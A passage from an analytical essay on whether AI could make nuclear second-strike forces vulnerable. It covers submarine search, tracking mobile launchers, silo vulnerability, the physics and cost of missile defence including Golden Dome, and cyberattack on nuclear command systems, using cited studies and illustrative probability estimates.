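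Moving submarines can slip into water that the hunters have already covered. The probability of finding one by time *t* is then roughly:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−NWvt/A)

Here *N* is the number of hunters, *W* is the width of the strip each one covers, *v* is their speed and *A* is the area. After about 180 days, the hunters have a 95 per cent chance of having found any particular submarine, but only a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of having found all five.

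To reach 95 per cent in a day, the United States would need about 375 hunters in each area, or nearly 1,900 altogether, but it had 50 attack submarines in 2022. If each hunter could detect submarines at 100 kilometres instead of 10, the search would take about 18 days instead of 180. These estimates favour the hunters because Stefanick assumes that they face no false alarms, decoys or attacks.

American missile submarines are even harder to find because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Two such hunters would need more than eight years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one submarine in 10 million square kilometres. Britain normally has only one submarine at sea, so it could lose its whole patrolling force to a single lucky detection.

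### Following a submarine from port

An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it left harbour. The United States did this with some success during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green used this history to argue that hidden nuclear forces have been much more vulnerable than most scholars believed.

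The record shows that a navy can track missile submarines for years, so they are detectable in principle. But the United States had advantages that it has since lost. Its submarines were quieter than the Soviet ones and could move faster without giving themselves away. This helped because passive sonar reveals only the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the target's distance, without falling behind or making more noise. In 2021 an American general described one of Russia's newest submarines as nearly as quiet as his own country's. China's are probably noisier, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. The US attack fleet is also about half the size it was in 1985, when it had 96 submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

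Underwater drones might provide enough vessels to track submarines. Pimpale considers them the only way to track a submarine continuously after a satellite has found it, and he expects AI to solve their main problem, operating without human control. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, warns that as drones multiply, the United States must prepare for a day when sensors everywhere make its missile submarines vulnerable.

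Stefanick accepts that drones will become much better at operating alone, but he argues that energy, noise and communication will still limit them. According to calculations in a Chinese study, one large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour before running out of energy in about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. A diesel engine would give the drone more range but also make it easy to hear. A small nuclear reactor would need so much soundproofing that the drone would cost nearly as much as a crewed attack submarine.

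The drones could instead take turns following the submarine. Nobody would know the submarine's route in advance, so a replacement would have to be waiting wherever the last drone ran low on energy. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, though signals that carry that far would probably be too loud to stay secret. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

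That number depends heavily on communication range. If a drone could release a radio buoy and summon a replacement from 100 kilometres away, the grid would need only about 1,000 drones. The buoy might alert the submarine, and the replacement would take hours to arrive, but a rich country could consider building 1,000 drones. Better communication would therefore threaten submarines more than smarter software would.

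The attacker could also attach a tracking beacon to a submarine's hull. Stefanick thinks this is unlikely to work, since the owner controls the port and can send robots to inspect the hull. The owner could also detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up. Drones that lay mines outside a port are more plausible, though they would not affect submarines already at sea.

### Who benefits from better sensors?

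Strategists call the guarded home waters of Russian and Chinese missile submarines "bastions". Stefanick expects new technology to help protect submarines more than it helps to find them, mainly because a new sensor is much easier to install and maintain in a bastion than on the far side of an ocean.

An attack submarine that enters a bastion to hunt missile submarines is itself hunted by the defender. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely as the intruder to make a detection in any given hour, they will find the intruder first three times out of four. The intruder is still in danger once it is following a missile submarine, because the missile submarine can lead it within range of seabed sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

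China announced in 2017 that it would spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer describe a larger plan called Transparent Ocean, with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok. Graham and Singer see a threat to American and allied submarines. If Stefanick is right, the network would be most effective close to China, where it would make China's own missile submarines safer from American anti-submarine forces. It would threaten American missile submarines only if China could extend it across the open Pacific.

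### What machine learning adds

AI can help most by combining evidence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning might combine faint traces from thousands of sonar, magnetic and satellite sensors with intercepted signals and human intelligence. Navies already do part of this. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that algorithms were combining acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors.

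How well a network of sensors can detect a submarine depends partly on how it combines their evidence. In the simpler method, each sensor decides for itself whether it has detected something and sends a short report. This uses little bandwidth, but it discards signals too weak to count as a detection on their own. Pooling the raw data and looking for a pattern that moves like a submarine can find weaker signals, but it needs much more communication, which an enemy can jam or cut.

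Both methods have to balance missed submarines against false alarms. Searching a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a system that wrongly reported a submarine once in every 10,000 decisions would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Making the system less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more submarines. A better algorithm improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Stefanick notes that when false alarms are dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power, because it links unrelated contacts into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist.

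In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) finds that, of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick likewise expects these submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

Others are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans could become far more transparent by the 2030s as AI begins to coordinate the search. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that the task of hiding missile submarines from future sensors "may be insuperable". Similar claims have been premature before. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported that new sensors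 and big-data computing were already making submarines much easier to detect, but ten years later Stefanick found that the range of passive sonar appeared to be shrinking.

AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who co-wrote the 2018 warning about AI and nuclear war, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can aid deception as much as detection. Submarines offer good opportunities for deception because a decoy can play a recording of a real submarine, and shallow water strips out the high frequencies that might expose the fake at long range. Russia's Surrogat drone, according to its designers, can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres. An AI system controlling such decoys could vary their behaviour to match what the searcher expects to find. The searcher would have little chance to train its own AI against the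 best decoys, because a sensible navy would keep them hidden until a war.

Pimpale replies that the country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. This argument is more convincing for software than for sensors, which take years to build and install across an ocean. Stefanick and Sanchez provide strong evidence that known methods, even with much better software, will not expose a whole submarine fleet. Their evidence is weaker for methods that nobody has thought of yet, and Winter-Levy accepts that advanced AI might discover one.

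### Mobile launchers

A missile launcher on a truck is easier to detect than a submarine because light and radar travel much farther through air than through seawater. To avoid being seen, crews have traditionally driven between hiding places in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud. Radar satellites weaken that tactic because radar works in darkness and through cloud.

Winter-Levy considers finding launchers a natural task for AI, since it involves recognising a pattern in many images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a rival has plenty of pictures for training a model. Even if AI only narrows down a launcher's location, the attacker can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads.

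An attacker needs fewer warheads to destroy a mobile launcher if they arrive soon after it is detected. Suppose a satellite detects a launcher that can drive at speed *v*, and warheads arrive *t* hours later. The launcher could be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where it was detected. If each warhead destroys launchers within a radius *r*, the attacker needs about (*vt*/*r*)² warheads to cover that area. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could travel 20 kilometres in the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. With a destructive radius of 4 kilometres, the attacker would need about 25 warheads for that one launcher, or 100 if it drove twice as fast. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine and arrived in 10 minutes, the attacker would need about 3 warheads for a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour.

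The speed and radius are invented, and a launcher that has to stay on roads can reach fewer places than the calculation allows for. An attacker could also reduce the number of warheads it needs by watching continuously and redirecting its missiles in flight. But the launchers' owner can easily raise that number again. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours about work by Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on how states could keep their launchers hidden. Some of his measures are cheap. Netting over roads interrupts tracking, so the attacker has to guess where the launcher went. Decoys add targets, so if a country has 100 launchers and the attacker needs 3 warheads for each, 300 convincing decoys would raise the total from 300 warheads to 1,200.

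Destroying or disabling satellites would have a larger effect, because launchers could move unseen during the gaps in coverage. In a three-hour gap, a launcher could drive 120 kilometres. Lalwani thinks states could attack satellites in a crisis or a war but are less likely to in peacetime, because it would be provocative.

These measures apply only when the launchers are already on the road. In Pimpale's longer version, the most feasible attack comes without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. The attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea. If the target had time to disperse its launchers, Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still locate most of them, but he admits that tunnels and decoys are fairly quick to build.

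Russia and China could reduce this danger without new technology by keeping some launchers moving at all times, though this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents. Launchers are more exposed to AI than submarines are, because satellites can already see them and better software would make use of existing images. But their owners also have cheaper ways to respond.

### Silos

A silo's survival depends on how close a warhead lands. The chance that one working warhead destroys it is roughly:

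p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

*R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *C* is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads aimed at it land. Suppose *R* is 200 metres. If *C* is also 200 metres, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If *C* falls to 100 metres, the chance rises to 94 per cent, and at 50 metres the silo's destruction is almost certain.

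Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better guidance had undermined hardening in this way, and that better sensors had undermined concealment. Pimpale reports that a secret US government study had already indicated in 1983 that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions.

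Those assumptions mattered, because some missiles fail however accurate they are. If one warhead in ten failed and the rest always destroyed their targets, sending one warhead to each silo would leave about 140 of the 1,398 intact. Sending two would leave about 14, provided the failures were independent. Sending two warheads to each of today's 400 American silos would use 800 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads and still leave about four silos intact.

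If the target launched its missiles on warning of an attack, the silos might also be empty when the warheads arrived. An attack by intercontinental missiles would give its leaders nearly 30 minutes to decide. Submarines close to the coast could shorten this, since a missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. In a 2006 study, Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond. They proposed hitting Russian garrisons and airfields with submarine missiles. Submarines, cruise missiles and bombers would carry out the first wave against the silos, followed by land-based missiles.

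Pimpale finds the plan plausible but points out several problems. The United States would need more submarines at sea than its usual eight or nine, and each extra one near the Russian coast would increase the risk of discovery. Russian satellites might notice the bombers preparing. Lieber and Press also wrote when Russia was still weak from the Soviet collapse. Pimpale calls this approach the least dependent on AI because it uses mostly existing weapons. AI might improve guidance or help coordinate the attack, but silos were vulnerable to accurate missiles long before current AI.

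Greater accuracy could also make an attack less deadly to civilians. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a weapon's explosive power, so a warhead that lands ten times closer can be a thousand times weaker and still destroy a silo. A 0.3-kiloton weapon could replace a 300-kiloton one. Pimpale, citing Lieber and Press's work on accuracy, suggests that such weapons could cut the death toll from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider a strike.

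However, small warheads suit only targets whose position the attacker knows precisely. A weapon a thousand times weaker has a tenth of the destructive radius and covers a hundredth of the area. In the launcher example, the attacker would need 2,500 small warheads instead of 25 large ones. A low-casualty strike on a country with dispersed mobile launchers would therefore require almost perfect tracking. Without it, the attacker would have to use large warheads and kill far more civilians.

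## Could AI block retaliation through missile defence or cyberattack?

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons might still avoid retaliation by shooting down the surviving missiles, or by disrupting the rival's command system so that the order to fire arrived too late or not at all. AI could help a missile shield react faster and tell warheads from decoys, but the shield would still need enormous numbers of interceptors in the right places. A cyberattack needs far less hardware, but its chances of success are much harder to judge from outside.

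### From launch to impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a defence has to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and destroy them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), in which physicists and engineers assess how well the United States could defend itself against North Korea, divides the flight into three phases.

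| Phase | Duration | Main difficulty for the defender | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | Reaching the missile in time | Recognising a launch and assigning an interceptor faster |
| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | Telling warheads from decoys | Comparing data from many sensors |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under a minute | Each battery protects only a small area | Predicting the final path |

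*Durations from the American Physical Society.*

Winter-Levy adds that AI might find new materials for lighter, more agile interceptors.

A shield against nuclear weapons has to work almost every time. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If a shield had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would have a 0.6 per cent chance of stopping all 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰), and on average five would get through. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one.

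Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to what a national shield could do, because it intercepts simple short-range rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* puts Iron Dome's claimed success rate at 80 to 90 per cent. Even if a national shield did as well against nuclear warheads, 10 to 20 out of every 100 would still arrive.

### Telling warheads from decoys

The defender can improve its odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor had a 50 per cent chance of success, ten would stop a warhead 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so 100 warheads would require 1,000 interceptors. But if nine convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the defender would have to shoot at 1,000 objects and need 10,000 interceptors. The real odds would probably be worse, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the next.

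In this example, software that could identify every decoy would save 9,000 interceptors, so telling warheads from decoys is the most valuable thing AI could add to midcourse defence. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could help, but as with submarine decoys, a rival would keep its best decoys hidden, so a model would have few examples to learn from. The rival could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. If a decoy matches a warhead's radar and heat signature closely enough, the sensors may not record any difference for the software to find.

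The United States has a midcourse missile defence system with interceptors in Alaska and California. Its tests have been scripted, and War on the Rocks reports that none has shown it can tell warheads from realistic decoys. The American Physical Society expects American defences to remain weak for the next 15 years, even against North Korea. If AI strengthens them sooner, it will most likely do so by making them better at telling warheads from decoys.

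### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of reach

Hitting a missile while its engines are burning would avoid the problem of decoys, because the missile has not yet released them. Only an interceptor that is already nearby can do this. Pimpale expects AI to make it affordable to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, ready to stop any missiles that survive a first strike.

A satellite in low orbit cannot stay over one place, so at any moment most orbiting interceptors are too far from a given launch site to hit a missile fired from it. Specialists call the ratio of interceptors in orbit to interceptors within reach the absentee ratio. The American Physical Society's study uses the example of the Hwasong-15, a North Korean liquid-fuel missile that burns for 289 seconds. Satellites would detect it about 45 seconds after launch and need another 20 seconds to work out its course.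 An interceptor could leave 65 seconds after the missile's launch at the earliest, and would have to hit it by 285 seconds to protect most of the United States. The study estimates that an interceptor could reach missiles about 1,000 kilometres away in those 220 seconds.

A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres. The interceptors in the example are spread between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, an area of about 360 million square kilometres. On average, only about one interceptor in 115 is close enough. Because coverage is uneven, it takes about 400 interceptors to keep at least one always within reach. Four missiles launched together would each need their own interceptor, which raises the total to 1,600.

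| Attack from North Korea | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

*Estimates from the American Physical Society. They assume that every interceptor works and leave Alaska and the northern edge of the country undefended.*

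The Hwasong-18 is harder to hit because it burns for only about 170 seconds. Removing a 30-second decision would reduce the number of interceptors needed against ten of these missiles by 20,000. Automation could therefore make a large difference, although the smaller figures in the table already include its benefits.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) considers a missile defence system that fires 15 seconds after a launch. It would require highly automated command and a breakthrough in sensors, and people would have essentially no time to decide whether to fire. The system might also attack a peaceful space rocket.

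The rival could cancel this gain by building missiles that burn faster. Stein and colleagues estimate that the missiles in China's new silos burn for 190 seconds. An interceptor that leaves 45 seconds after such a missile is launched has 145 seconds to reach it while it is still burning. If automation cuts the delay to 15 seconds, the interceptor has 175 seconds. The area it can cover grows with the square of that time, so the defender needs about 30 per cent fewer interceptors. If the rival then shortens the burn to 100 seconds, the interceptor has only 85 seconds, and the defender needs nearly three times as many interceptors as before automation ((145/85)² ≈ 2.9). Richard Garwin, an American physicist, estimated in 1990 that a missile with this shorter burn would need to weigh only 5 per cent more.

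Faster interceptors would extend the defender's reach, but they would be much heavier at launch. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass is at least e^(v/u), where *v* is the speed it gains and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a rocket must start with about 4 times its final mass to gain 4 kilometres a second, and about 14 times to gain 8. AI could make the electronics and structure lighter, but it could not change this equation. Stein and colleagues found that the fastest interceptors they considered produced the smallest but most expensive constellations.

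Small, cheap satellites may not be enough to stop missiles in the boost phase. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, published by defensehub, reports the physicist David Wright's calculation that a satellite able to attack missiles in this phase would weigh about 2,490 kilograms. A constellation of 240-kilogram satellites would leave more than three-quarters of the sky at middle latitudes uncovered.

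The missile shield Pimpale describes might stop the missiles from one surviving submarine, but two or three submarines could overwhelm it. If a submarine's 16 missiles burned out as quickly as the Hwasong-18, the defender would need 25,600 interceptors to cover them, even if it took no time to decide and no interceptor failed. It would need still more to cover the high latitudes where Russian submarines patrol.

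Missile defence is also relatively more expensive than in his example, where an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile. The American Physical Society estimates that a $20 million missile could force the defender to spend about 1,000 times as much. It accepts that cheap commercial launches and satellites could cut the cost of a shield tenfold or more. If AI cut the cost another tenfold, the defender would still spend about ten dollars for every dollar its rival spent.

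### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield that would include interceptors in space. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has begun with a narrower goal. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first phase would "deter a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. A decapitation strike is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. A second phase, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, and other technology that is not ready yet.

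The cost estimates vary widely, partly because they describe different systems. In May 2025 Trump said the shield would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. Guetlein now expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

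That estimate includes 7,800 armed satellites at $22 million each, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The satellites would last only five years because of air resistance at their low altitude, so replacing them would cost roughly $34 billion a year. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the space layer could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 satellites. Even with its ground-based layers, the whole system would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

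Other cost estimates are higher still. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive system and more than $6 trillion for a robust space layer alone. Winter-Levy gave a figure of around $3.5 trillion for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Guetlein rejects the outside estimates, telling lawmakers that they simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right that mass production would bring prices down. But even assuming a price of only $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low, Stein and colleagues estimated initial costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the threat.

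Their cheapest case is a defence against Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile. Sarmat burns slowly and may carry about ten warheads, which it would release one after another. For about $4 billion, two interceptors could reach each missile in the larger of Sarmat's two silo fields before it released its last warhead, but after it had released most of the others.

The United States has not yet shown that it can build the space layer. The Space Force has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, which must test interceptors in orbit by 2028. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with space-based interceptors if they cost too much.

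### Ways around a shield

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, co-chaired the American Physical Society's study. One of the study's main points is that a missile shield leads rivals to build more weapons long before it works well enough to give decisive protection. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker has large advantages over the defender, and pointed to Grego's work on the subject.

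Besides adding decoys, the attacker can launch many missiles at once. Stein and colleagues describe a tactic in which a country first fires missiles from its silos to use up the nearest satellite-based interceptors, then launches mobile missiles through the gap. The second launch would have to follow quickly because, according to the American Physical Society, other satellites would fill the gap in about 200 seconds. Planning the satellites' orbits carefully could make this harder.

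Hypersonic glide vehicles are another option. A rocket launches them, then they glide and turn within the atmosphere, so the defender cannot predict their path as easily as a ballistic warhead's. Russia's Sarmat missile is meant to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from many American radars and interceptors. Interceptors in orbit could still attack either weapon during its boost phase, soon after launch.

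The other side could also attack the shield. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at about a fortieth of the defender's cost. The anti-satellite missiles Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the weapons in that study. Russia has also deployed lasers with its mobile missile divisions to dazzle satellites. American officials believe it is also working on an orbital nuclear weapon, which could disable many satellites at once.

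Some weapons would avoid a missile shield altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles without a crew. Countries could also use cruise missiles, launch underwater drones near ports, or smuggle a nuclear device into enemy territory before a war. Winter-Levy compares smuggling a device to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia.

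These methods are slower or riskier than a missile launch, and a government would have to prepare most of them in advance. But retaliation does not need to be fast to deter an attack, because a torpedo that reached a coastal city days after a first strike would still punish the attacker. AI could help the leading state find such weapons, but it would then have to defend its coasts, ports and borders as well as its skies.

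A shield could also be used in an attack on a rival's command system. The American Physical Society notes that interceptors in orbit could hit any satellite, including those in very high orbits. The owner of a space-based shield could therefore threaten the satellites that warn its rival of an attack.

### What an attack on command systems could achieve

American NC3 consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and command posts in bunkers, vehicles and aircraft. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that many non-nuclear networks also feed into this system or could connect to it. He thinks the line between nuclear and non-nuclear systems is even more blurred in some other nuclear states.

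AI could make some physical targets easier to hit, including mobile command posts. It would do little against bunkers about 700 metres underground, because attackers may already know where they are and the bunkers can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as both the most plausible and the most uncertain way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

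An attacker might be able to block retaliation by delaying a warning system, without taking it over. If warheads will land in 30 minutes and leaders need 15 to understand a warning and order a launch, any disruption longer than 15 minutes would mean their missiles were still in their silos at impact. Conflicting sensor reports could have the same effect, because a careful leader may wait for better evidence if some sensors report an attack and others show nothing. Pimpale considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack a warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would let an attacker delay it or make its owners trust it less.

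A short delay is much less useful against submarines at sea, which can fire hours or days later. To prevent that, the attacker would have to keep them cut off from their government until it had found and destroyed them. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack could give an attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers, but the extra time helps only if the attacker has some way to find them.

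Using AI within NC3 could create new weaknesses. Shanahan warns that errors could spread from one system to another, and that leaders under stress may trust a machine too much. A rival could exploit these weaknesses by feeding false information into systems that influence nuclear decisions. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. He does not name particular systems, so it is unclear how close these tools are to launch decisions.

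### What protects them

Nuclear states run several communication networks on different frequencies and with different software, and some of their equipment may not be digital at all. If four independent links could each carry the order to fire, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one would have about a 66 per cent chance of cutting all four (0.9⁴). The order would still get through about one time in three. A flaw shared by all four links would make the attack much easier, so different kinds of equipment offer better protection than extra copies of the same kind.

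Old hardware helps defenders because attackers cannot use the internet to reach a device that has no network connection. This protection may weaken as states modernise. Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that digital replacements for old equipment bring new vulnerabilities, and that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces adds risks. However, newer systems may also be easier to monitor and repair, which would help defenders.

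AI has become much better at cyberattack. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Pimpale points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which has discovered software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far models can get through simulated networks, known as ranges.

These results make it more likely that AI will find flaws in the software ordinary companies and governments use, but they do not show that a model could get into a nuclear network, let alone disable enough of it at the right moment. The people who build a cyber range know its layout, and a model that fails there can start again. A nuclear network is secret, may have no connection to anything the attacker can reach, and has defenders who can also use AI. The attacker would probably also need to keep its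 access undetected for a long time. If the defenders discovered it, they could fix the flaw, and they might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

For the same reason, the attacker could not safely rehearse on the real network. It would have to build a copy, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a closely guarded system. Better AI could run far more trials on the copy, but those trials could not reveal a backup link the attacker did not know about.

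### Retaliation without an order

Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an instruction to retaliate. Cutting Britain's communications would not cancel that instruction, and the silence might help convince the commander that the country had been destroyed. An attacker would therefore have to destroy the submarine as well, or keep its commander believing that Britain had survived.

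Winter-Levy describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as a Cold War system that would trigger retaliation automatically if it judged that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. He says Russia may still have similar measures. An attacker would have to disable such a system as well as the ordinary chain of command, without knowing exactly which signals would set it off. If the attacker failed to disable it, killing the leaders could trigger the launch that the attack was meant to prevent.

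## Would a government trust such a capability enough to strike?

A disarming first strike has to destroy every weapon that could be used to retaliate, so a small chance of missing each one can add up to a large chance of failure. If a hypothetical country had 108 hidden missile submarines and mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, would have only about a 34 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁸). At 99.9 per cent each, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each one could be no more than about 1 in 11,000.

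Kristensen and Korda report that China has six missile submarines and 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If all 138 were hidden, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have about a one in four chance of destroying them all.

The United States has fewer platforms to hide. It has no mobile launchers, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* puts the number of its missile submarines on patrol at eight to ten. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine would destroy all ten about 90 per cent of the time. But each American submarine carries far more warheads than a Chinese truck, so missing even one would expose the attacker to much greater retaliation.

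### What one survivor could do

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of Russia's newest missile submarines, the Borei class, carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads per missile. Russia may have reduced the load to four per missile to stay within New START. An American submarine carries 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

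| Submarine | Missiles it can carry | Warheads probably on board |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Ohio class | 20 | about 90 |
| Russia, Borei class | 16 | 64–96 |
| France | 16 | about 80 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | about 40 |
| China | 12 | about 12 |

*Estimates from Kristensen and Korda, except the Russian load, from Kristensen and colleagues, and the American load, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The French load divides 240 warheads among three operational submarines.*

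American ballistic missile submarines now have 20 missiles each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and each missile usually carries four or five warheads, for a total of 80 to 100 per submarine. Higher figures are common. Winter-Levy, for example, told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. That was nearly true when American submarines had 24 missiles, which could carry eight warheads each, or 192 in all.

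Even the lower figures are enough to destroy a country's largest cities. Each warhead on a Borei submarine has a yield of about 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Pimpale expects a country that had lost most of its arsenal to aim the rest at cities and industry. He assumes the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. They would stop about 24 of the 64 warheads from one submarine, leaving about 40, even if the submarine used no decoys.

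A Chinese missile truck that survives a strike is a smaller threat than a surviving Russian submarine. Most of China's mobile intercontinental missiles carry one warhead, and the rest carry up to three. If each American interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, four would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping a single one (1 − 0.45⁴), provided they could tell it from decoys and their failures were independent. A modest missile defence could therefore make a strike that destroys nearly all of China's trucks more tempting, while doing little against the missiles of a Russian submarine that the strike missed.

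### When failures come together

The 34 per cent figure assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. But many attacks would depend on the same satellites, software and plan, so a single flaw could make many of them fail at once.

Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's system works perfectly and a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as an inability to identify an unfamiliar type of tunnel or a particular decoy. If the system is flawed, the attacker has only an 80 per cent chance of destroying each platform. Averaged across both cases, the chance of destroying any one platform is still 99 per cent.

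The chance of destroying all 108 platforms rises from 34 per cent to about 95 per cent. But when the attack fails, about 22 platforms survive. If failures were independent, the chance of six or more surviving would be less than one in a thousand.

If failures are correlated, complete success is more likely, but failure would be much worse. The risk is also harder to measure. An attacker could estimate the rate of independent failures by counting misses in trials and exercises, but a shared flaw might not appear until the war, so the attacker's leaders would have to guess whether its probability was 1, 5 or 30 per cent.

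### Is 90 per cent worth anything?

Scholars and governments have argued for decades about what a nearly successful strike would be worth. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought.

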